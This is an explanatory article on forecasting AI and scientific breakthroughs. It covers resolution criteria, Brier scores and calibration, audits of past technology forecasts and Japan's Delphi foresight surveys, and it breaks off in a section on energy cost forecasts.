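# Forecasting when AI research breakthroughs will come, and the indicators used to watch for them

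## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

Technology forecasting means predicting when, or with what probability, a technical or scientific result will arrive. Forecasters of research breakthroughs survey experts, run tournaments with scored questions, extend measured trends, and build models or scenarios of how a field might develop. Governments, investors and laboratories use these forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Much of the recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the dates it predicted have now passed.

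One of those dates concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments) in which year an AI system would win gold there. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who had been arguing about how fast AI would advance, gave probabilities of under 8% and over 16% respectively, according to the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. None of these forecasters thought the medal likely.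 But events with a probability of 8% happen about one time in twelve, so a single result cannot show that 8% was an unreasonable estimate. People also disagree about what the medal was evidence of.

### Breakthroughs, milestones and wide use

A breakthrough is a research result that makes something possible for the first time. That definition is too vague for a forecast, so forecasters have to tie a breakthrough to a milestone, a stated achievement whose date others can record, such as a test score or a solved problem.

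AI can reach a milestone without much of a breakthrough. Google and OpenAI both announced experimental language models that had solved the same five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this reveals little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. If so, a different set of problems could have changed when AI won gold, without any change in the models. Christiano had made a similar point, estimating that a system able to solve only certain kinds of problem, including geometry and functional equations, would win gold in 10 to 20% of years.

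A real advance can also leave everyday work unchanged. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists convened by the company said on 10 November that they were satisfied with the proof. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, calls the proof a "very important milestone" but thinks it is unlikely to change how physicists work.

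Wide use therefore has to be forecast separately. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workflows, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the same lag can't be assumed for AI. The distinction still resolves some apparent disagreements, since a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

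### Why resolution criteria matter

Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, for judging a forecast true or false. Different criteria can give different verdicts on the same event, as happened with the IMO gold. The tournament counted it as achieved, but the market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) closed at "No" on 29 July because the winning models were experimental. A third question, on the betting site Polymarket, was meant to resolve "Yes" if any AI won gold by the end of 2025, but it named two prize schemes, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, as the deciding sources. According to Yudkowsky, the Grand Challenge required the AI's code to be public before the first day of the contest. In the trades listed in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, "No" sold at 99.9 cents on the dollar, so a trader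 who had correctly forecast the medal and bought "Yes" stood to lose the stake.

Christiano's detailed criteria allowed no partial credit. The system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours, and its makers had to choose the software and settings before they saw the problems, so that a company could not run a hundred systems and report only the one that won. The deadline was still ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before the 2025 contest. Christiano later wrote that he would have said 10% instead of 8% if the AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and a much higher probability if it could attempt any past olympiad at any time.

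A rule also has to settle who certifies the result, and when. This matters now for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave 81% to AI solving one of them by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed a solution on 8 September 2026, with a version in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it, according to Hindustan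 Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the statement at the top of the code is actually the Riemann hypothesis. Depending on the rule, the event forecast for 2040 may already have happened, or the question may still be open.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level. A referee can't check whether that has been achieved, so forecasting platforms use a list of concrete feats instead. Sarma and colleagues point out that these narrower criteria are easier to meet, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

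### Dates, probabilities and medians

A forecaster can fix a date and give a probability ("8% by the 2025 olympiad"), or fix a probability and give a date ("50% by November 2025"). If a forecaster gives dates for several probabilities, readers can plot them as a curve and read off the probability for a given date.

The date at 50% is the median, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before it as after. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), a question on a public forecasting platform about the informatics contest, had a group median of 28 November 2025, with the middle half of the probability running from 1 March 2025 to 17 December 2026. It resolved at 3 February 2025, about ten months before the median and four weeks before the range began. A miss like this is not surprising, because half of all outcomes should fall outside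 a range of this kind. A forecaster's median is easily confused with the median of a group's answers, which is the middle answer when they are put in order and may hide wide disagreement.

Many of the most quoted forecasts cannot be judged yet because their target dates have not arrived. In a 2023 survey, for example, AI researchers gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist by 2047. Part of such a forecast may be judged sooner if the forecaster also gave a probability for an earlier date, such as 2030. Revisions are also informative. If a forecaster's median date keeps moving in the same direction each year, the earlier medians left out something the forecaster could have learned to expect.

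Grading only the questions that have resolved biases the result. A question that asks for a date closes when the event happens and otherwise stays open, so events that happen early are counted first. The closed questions alone will therefore suggest that forecasters predicted dates that were too late, even if they did not. This applies to the IMO question, which asked for a year. The fair procedure is to pick a cut-off date, take every question asked, and score the probability that each forecaster gave to the event happening by then, including the events that did not happen.

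### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them should happen.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. If a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and eight come true, eight forecasts contribute 0.2² = 0.04 each and two contribute 0.8² = 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. If only five come true, the average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. On the IMO question alone, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95 and one of 8.6% scores 0.84.

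A little algebra separates the two things that the score mixes. If a forecaster says *p* on many occasions and the event happens in a share *q* of them, the average score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the calibration error. It is zero when eight of the ten events happen, and 0.3² = 0.09 when five do. The second term is the uncertainty that remains among events the forecaster gave the same probability. It is 0.16 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Since the first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

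However, a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Luke Muehlhauser, in a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of someone who announces a 50% chance of heads before every toss of a fair coin. The same problem can be less obvious. If two questions in ten come true, a forecaster who answers 20% to all ten is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16, without any idea which two will happen. One who gives 70% to the two that happen and 10% to the other eight scores 0.026. The second forecaster has discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The earlier example also produced a score of 0.16, but for a quite different set of questions. A Brier score means little unless one knows how hard the questions were.

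The usual remedy is to compare the forecaster with a simple method on the same questions. The method may be a base rate (how often similar events have happened), a "no change" rule, or a straight extension of the current trend. These methods are surprisingly hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either "no change" or trend extension on the 38 questions that had resolved, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not outperform trend extension.

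Breakthrough forecasts are hard to compare with a simple baseline. A baseline of "no change" would have wrongly predicted no IMO gold in 2025. It is wrong about every breakthrough that happens, but it scores very well on the far more numerous occasions when nothing happens. A base rate requires a class of similar events, and people can argue about which past contests or theorems belong in it.

### Why a decade is so hard to grade

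A forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns. Good evidence on calibration is scarce at horizons of ten years or more. Muehlhauser looked for it and found mostly vague wording, few stated probabilities and no baselines for comparison. Even clearly specified forecasts take at least ten years to check at these horizons, and by then the forecasters may be using other methods. Results at short horizons are a doubtful substitute because skill on precise questions about next year may not carry over to vague questions about the 2040s.

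Asking more questions helps less than one might expect. A forecaster might give an 80% chance to each of fifty predictions about AI in 2035, covering coding, mathematics, robots, drug design and other areas. If AI advances quickly, nearly all fifty may come true. If it stalls, perhaps ten will. Either way, the fifty forecasts are in effect a single bet on the pace of progress.

Correlated questions provide less information about a forecaster's calibration than independent ones. If *n* questions all have the same correlation *r* with one another, they carry about as much information about the average as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. Fifty questions with a correlation of 0.3 (a figure chosen for illustration) are therefore equivalent to about three independent ones. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of fifty events an 80% chance. Chance would typically move the share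 that comes true about 6 percentage points away from 80% if the events were independent, but about 22 points if they had this correlation. With that much variation, a forecaster who says 80% when the events really have a 60% chance could easily appear well calibrated. Adding a thousand more questions of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 3.3 here.

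Overlap between questions probably affects the record we already have. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four AI questions, one about the International Mathematical Olympiad and three about tests of language models. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, so missing all four in the same direction is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four unrelated misses would be. Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. A fair test of forecasters needs questions from several fields and more than one decade.

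### Terms for measuring AI progress

Researchers compare AI systems by testing them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models then scored in the high 80s, as Sarma and colleagues recount.

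The task-length horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, either 50% or 80%, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. A 50% horizon of five hours means the system succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, not that the system works for five hours. The task-length horizon is unrelated to the forecast horizon.

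The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, so researchers can keep comparing models after any single benchmark saturates. The index reflects only the abilities its benchmarks test.

A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before the event of interest, and its lead time is the time between that change and the event. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at silver-medal level, which traders on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* noticed at once. Gold followed twelve months later, so the silver result had a lead time of one year. One case is weak evidence that such near misses are useful indicators. One would also have to count the near misses that were not followed by success.

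## Old technology forecasts checked decades later

People made long-range technology forecasts in the 1950s and 1960s, and researchers have since graded several old lists of forecasts. The headline figures range from 3% to 89% correct. Some of that spread reflects how good the forecasters were, but much of it reflects what the graders counted as correct.

### A 1967 list for the year 2000

One of the most famous lists of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations as very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds grade the list independently. They used a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", and 5 meant a prediction that made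 them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average grade of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

The panel gave its best grades to forecasts such as business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to the home, and its worst to months-long human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to computing and communication equipment already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967.

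Whether 45% is a good result depends partly on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) tried to infer this from their text. Kahn and Wiener said they would probably endorse 90 to 95% of the items on the list, which could mean several things. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If these 25 were the less likely innovations, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the original 100 a probability above 83%.

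On that reading, they were far too confident. If they gave every item a 90% chance, then with 45% coming true, the calibration error is (0.90 − 0.45)² = 0.20 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.25. These add up to a Brier score of 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

Kahn and Wiener might have objected to being scored, since they wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks this disclaimer applied to their broad scenarios and not to the list, which seems right because they called the listed items "very likely". Vague wording is a bigger problem for scoring. The panel disagreed most about forecasts like "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost anything could satisfy.

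### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018) reported a much higher score in a later audit, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They searched publications from the 1990s for claims about the weapons and equipment of 2020 and extracted 81 forecasts from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields, with at least four graders for each forecast. A technology counted as available if any developed country had built and tested a working system, was selling one, or was using one, even experimentally. Graders could give partial credit, and when they disagreed, Kott and Perconti gave more weight to those who knew the field best.

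The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also report that 81% of the forecasts were at least half right. By their counts, 59 of the 81 forecasts, or 73%, met the stricter standard of scoring above one half. They report that 89% pointed to an area where researchers had made significant advances and were still active. A forecast can do that even if the technology it predicted doesn't exist, so the 89% figure may interest someone choosing research topics but is little help in judging whether forecasts get dates right.

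Like Albright, they found that information technology was easier to forecast. The 38 forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. If the two groups were equally predictable, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, or 3.5% of the time if half-right forecasts count as misses. The gap is slightly exaggerated because the sources contradicted each other in four forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets. Some predicted airborne lasers and electromagnetic guns by 2020, while another predicted that neither would be available, so about half of the four had to be wrong. Leaving them out would raise the average for the weapons, protection and vehicles group only to about 0.67.

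There are other reasons to treat the 0.76 with some care. Kott and Perconti dropped statements too vague to grade and removed caveats from the rest, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". They also published in 2018, two years before the forecasts' target date, so they may have graded as misses a few forecasts that came true in the remaining time. Both worked at the Army's own research laboratory, and they conclude that forecasts like these are useful to people who manage research.

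### Forecasts that name a year

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a much worse one from Fye and colleagues, who in 2013 graded technology forecasts that each predicted the year of an event. About 38 to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking eleven or more years ahead.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different tests. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1970 about 2000, that means any time from 1991 to 2009. An event in 1985 would be a miss under this rule but a success for Kott and Perconti, who asked only whether the technology existed by the target date. The 14% figure also doesn't cover thirty-year horizons, since Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts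 of more than twenty years as outliers. Still, the drop in success rate they found at longer horizons is striking, because the 30% rule gives long forecasts more years of leeway than short ones.

Carie Mullins, one of that study's co-authors, described in a 2012 report how the team built the data set. Open Philanthropy later commissioned her to do a follow-up on forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. The 2018 follow-up treated every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen, including forecasts that something would be true "by 2000". Muehlhauser thinks this led to many odd verdicts and advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

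He also doubts that audits can reveal which forecasting methods work best, because forecasters choose their own methods and subjects. If people who extend trend lines mostly write about computers, and people who rely on expert opinion mostly write about medicine, a difference in accuracy may be due to the subject rather than the method. To separate the effects of method and subject, researchers would need to assign different methods to the same questions, which hardly any study of old forecasts can do.

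### Early predictions about AI

The early record of long-range forecasts about artificial intelligence is poor, even though the field should be a good case for such forecasts if computing is easier to predict than other fields. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

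People remember that prediction partly because it failed so badly, so it can't be treated as typical. Armstrong and Sotala were more systematic in 2012, using a database of 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. If people keep giving that answer decade after decade, the early predictions have already been wrong, and the answer is little help in estimating when human-level AI will arrive.

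Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. AI Impacts, a research group, later found an error in the paper's comparisons, so this conclusion is less reliable than their finding of a cluster. Even without the error, the comparison with failed predictions is awkward, because a prediction can only have failed if its date has passed, and those predictions tend to have short horizons.

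Many well-known claims about AI give no date by which to check them. Armstrong and Sotala's examples include a claim that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment, and a plan to build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it. Nobody can mark the first as wrong until such an AI exists, or the second until someone tries it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five famous cases. Two are philosophical criticisms of AI by Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. Another is *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book by the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil that contains dozens of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Graders have kept returning to Kurzweil largely because his predictions can be checked.

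### The dispute over futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection was that nobody can predict that far ahead, so he commissioned a small consultancy, Arb Research, to grade predictions from the nonfiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for making correct predictions. Arb gathered about a third of their nonfiction and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". The success rates in Karnofsky (2022), *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, cover predictions at least 30 years ahead and leave out the ambiguous group. The last two columns here give the rates with that group counted as all wrong or all right.

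| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Ambiguous as wrong | Ambiguous as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Karnofsky finds Asimov impressive because many of his correct predictions were not obvious. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Of the predictions Arb rated difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky thinks that if casual guesses can be right about half the time, careful work on long-range questions is worth taking seriously.

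The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict the same year. He graded the predictions of well-known futurists from Wikipedia's list, reading them as literally as he could. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%, while several others were too vague to score. Luu blames a superficial grasp of the subjects and the assumption that exponential growth would continue. Many of the failed predictions were about computers, so the advantage that Albright found for computing doesn't protect a forecaster who exaggerates the trend. The people Luu thinks did well, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, knew their fields in detail. But he admits that he picked them from memory, so they are weak evidence that deep knowledge made their forecasts more accurate.

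Part of this dispute arises because Luu and Karnofsky mostly assessed different people. Luu accepts that the three novelists would still score far better than his futurists if near misses counted as wrong. Kurzweil is the only one of Luu's futurists whom Karnofsky also discusses, and estimates of his accuracy vary widely. Kurzweil has claimed 86%, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct, including 12 that were a year or two off. Luu checked the list that Peter Diamandis, a business associate of Kurzweil's, had cited for that claim, and found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could judge were correct, or about 7%.

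An audit that Armstrong organised in 2020 falls between the two. He had 34 volunteers grade 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they answered "true" or "weakly true" 24% of the time and "false" or "weakly false" 67% of the time. An earlier audit of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 found about as many hits as misses, and Karnofsky calls his overall record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

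Luu objects that these percentages are shares of votes, not shares of predictions, and that volunteers could skip predictions. When he averaged the grades for each prediction and rounded the result, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true". The skipping probably matters less than he suggests, since 24 of the 34 volunteers graded the whole list. His own measure is also severe. The same rounding makes 32 predictions "false" and leaves 70, two-thirds of the list, in between. Kurzweil's record looks mediocre or hopeless depending mostly on how one counts those 70.

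### One forecast, two grades

Arb's data include the claim that "the computer's ability to foster human creativity may well be utilized to its fullest". Arb marked it "unambiguously right", and computers did become important creative tools. Luu would not grade it, because "may well" makes it impossible to falsify. Both positions are defensible, but Luu's rule would exclude a forecast that Arb counts as correct, and a large collection of old nonfiction will contain many sentences like this one.

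Compound predictions cause similar trouble. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marks this wrong because only the book-sized computers came true. A grader who split it into four predictions would record one hit and three misses, and one who gave partial credit might award a quarter of a point. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, which reported the audit of the 2009 predictions, raised this problem and also noted that "people use X" can mean that most people do or that somebody somewhere does.

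Grading a forecast on its general direction instead of its exact wording can raise its score considerably. Luu scored nine of Yegge's predictions from 2004 at 4.5 out of 9 (50%) as written. He puts the score at 7 or 8 out of 9 (78% or 89%) if Yegge gets credit for being right about the general direction.

Writing more careful grading rules only partly reduces disagreement between graders. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract predictions from an Asimov article and grade them on a scale like Arb's. Of the ten predictions that Arb had also extracted, the model gave seven the same grade as Arb and was generally harsher on the other three. Spicer had already adjusted his instructions to bring the grades closer together, so the real disagreement is probably larger.

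Luu's literal grading is more relevant to someone who needs to know whether a particular result will exist by a particular year. Karnofsky's argument requires only that people can sometimes predict the broad outline of the future thirty years ahead, and the record of Asimov and Clarke gives that claim some support.

### What the audits cannot show

Selection affects all of these results. Kahn, Asimov and Kurzweil were famous, and nobody has graded a random sample of what people predicted in 1967. Forecasters also choose which predictions to mention when they advertise their records. Luu points out that someone with 20 successes in 500 attempts is right 4% of the time, but can still fill a page with impressive predictions.

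Graders also know how history turned out, which can bias them either way. Gavin Leech, who worked on Arb's audit, noticed he often smirked at a claim from the 1950s before realising it had come true under another name. Hindsight can also make a vague forecast look precise. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. A modern reader thinks of the internet, but Muehlhauser notes in his review for Open Philanthropy that the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

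Because the forecasters almost never stated probabilities, usually only their hit rates can be reported. Arb tried to allow for difficulty by rating each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. But those ratings are guesses made in 2022 about what seemed obvious in Asimov's day. One small study, described by Kott and Perconti, can be compared with chance. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 scenarios for mental health care and expected nine to happen by 2011 and nine not to. They were right about 13. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something, but a well-informed person could have done better than chance without any special skill at forecasting.

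An audit of a list of forecasts counts predicted technologies that never arrived, but not important ones that nobody predicted. For breakthroughs, this is perhaps the most serious gap. Kott and Perconti call it a profound limitation of their study, and argue that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as wrongly predicting one. A forecaster can even build an excellent record by avoiding bold predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets when Luu reviewed them, mostly by betting against other people's dramatic claims. Luu observes that this approach would never predict a big change until it was already very likely.

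## Expert forecasts in other sciences

Japan's government surveys provide a more systematic record of forecasts than old books, which contain only the predictions their writers happened to make. About every five years since 1971, the government has asked more than a thousand experts when particular technologies will arrive, and it has gone back to check the older answers. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the surveys since the fifth, in 1992.

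### How the Japanese surveys work

Panels of specialists first write a list of topics, short statements such as "development of an HIV vaccine". For the eleventh survey, in 2019, seven panels with 74 members wrote 702 topics. NISTEP then asked experts how important each topic was, how Japan compared with its competitors, which policies would help, and when the technology would first be feasible anywhere in the world. Respondents chose the date from a list of mostly five-year periods.

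The method is a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. In 2019, 6,697 people answered the first round and 5,352 the second. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that a second round moved the expected date back by two or three years for about 20% of topics, and narrowed the spread of answers for about half. A narrower spread does not mean a more accurate forecast, because people who move towards the majority view narrow it whether or not the majority is right.

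The topics are also partly goals. For the ninth survey, in 2010, NISTEP told its panels to define "what we should do from now onward" to solve national and global problems. Ministries, funders and companies use the results to plan research, according to NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024). A forecast could therefore help bring about the technology it predicts.

### What "70% realised" means

Expert panels reviewed the first five surveys in 2009 and judged that around 70% of the topics had been realised (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). A later review of 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys also found that about 70% had been realised (Institute for Future Engineering [未来工学研究所], 2023, *未来科学技術の実現状況調査*). The later result is a little more impressive than it looks, since the 2009 panels had marked 147 of those topics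 as unrealised.

However, the 70% does not measure how well experts predicted dates. The 2009 panels often could not establish when a technology had arrived, so they did not compare expected and actual years. A technology expected in 1985 that arrived in 2005 still counted as a success.

Most of the topics in the 70% are ones that the panels called "partly realised". The table shows the grades each survey received about twenty years after publication, taken from the Institute for Future Engineering's earlier *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011).

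| Survey | Year of review | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

The 1992 survey scores 10% if partly realised topics earn no credit, 39% if they earn half credit and 68% if they earn full credit. The panels called a topic partly realised when only some parts of it had come true, and also when it had come true on one reading but not on another. The second kind mostly reflects bad wording rather than the state of the technology, so judging whether Japanese experts were good forecasters would require separate counts of the two.

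The review panels were not always consistent either. Respondents in 1971 expected a system that would keep traffic flowing smoothly in cities of more than a million people, and reviewers judged this unrealised. The 1982 version was more demanding because it required wide use in cities of more than half a million, yet reviewers marked it as partly realised. The panels settled each grade by discussion, according to the Japanese original of Yokoo's article, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010).

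The fall in fully realised topics from 28% to 10% does not necessarily show a decline in forecasting skill, because the lists also changed. Topics that experts expected relatively soon made up 24% of the 1971 list and less than 2% of the 1992 list. Later lists also had more topics about the wide use of a technology, which reviewers find hard to grade and often mark as partly realised.

### Which topics came early, late or never

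Topics that experts expected soon were more likely to come true than those they expected later. Results also differed greatly between fields. Transport and energy did badly. Health, life science, the environment and safety did well if partly realised topics are counted, while information technology did well when only fully realised topics are counted. Kott and Perconti also found an advantage for information technology in military forecasts.

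The reasons for failure also differed by field. For unrealised medical topics, reviewers blamed technical problems at least 75% of the time. In energy, transport and space, cost was often as important as technical problems. In communications, about 30% of the unrealised topics from the 1987 and 1992 surveys failed because another technology replaced them. For example, experts in 1992 expected an international network of digital telephone lines (ISDN) to reach almost every country by 2004. Countries were connected, but through a different technology. Reviewers who grade the exact wording will count this forecast as a miss, although a government that had prepared for worldwide digital communication would have benefited.

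Some forecast dates were too late. In the 1992 survey, experts expected 46 life-science topics to arrive in 2010 or later, but reviewers at the end of 2009 judged that 29 of them had already been fully or partly realised. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early. Yokoo concludes that it is risky to assume life-science advances must take a long time.

This conclusion depends heavily on counting topics that were only partly realised. Yokoo lists 13 topics that arrived more than five years earlier than forecast, nine of them in life science or health, and all 13 are rated only "partly realised". They include explaining the biological basis of human emotion, and AI that imitates the brain's thought processes. It is hard to say what would count as a partial explanation of emotion, so a generous panel could easily have decided that one existed by 2009.

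The prevention of cancer metastasis (its spread to other parts of the body) is a clearer case, because experts kept moving its expected date back. In 1977 they expected a practical method by 1993, 16 years away. By 1992 they expected one in 2007 or 2011, depending on which of two panels had listed the topic, so the goal was still 15 or 19 years away. In 2010 they expected a drug by 2023 and its general use in hospitals by 2032.

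Cloning, by contrast, came sooner than experts seemed to expect. Those who answered NISTEP's sixth survey expected the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015, but early in 1997, just after they answered, scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from a body cell. Yokoo treats this as a typical weakness of Delphi surveys, which report the median and so lose the views of a far-sighted minority. But the Japanese wording of the topic refers to *practical use* of the technique, which a single sheep does not demonstrate. The forecast was therefore less wrong than it seems, though it gave readers no reason to expect a cloned sheep in 1997.

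A survey also can't forecast something that is missing from its list. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (岸本 and 富澤, 2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched all twelve surveys for topics that mention AI and found 13 in 1987, five in 2001, one in 2005 and none in 2010. The number then rose to six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the latest survey. Their search would miss a topic on speech recognition, for example, if it did not use the term. Even so, the panels had stopped writing about AI just as the present boom was beginning, and resumed after interest had returned elsewhere.

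Few Delphi surveys in other fields have been followed up, and the results are mixed. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked the 1981 mental health scenarios mentioned earlier and found that the forecasters did somewhat better than chance. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had lost faith in the whole project.

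### Experts and models on energy costs

Cost forecasts are easier to grade than forecasts on most of the Japanese topics, because costs can be measured. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019, and with what simple statistical models would have predicted from the data available when the experts made their forecasts.

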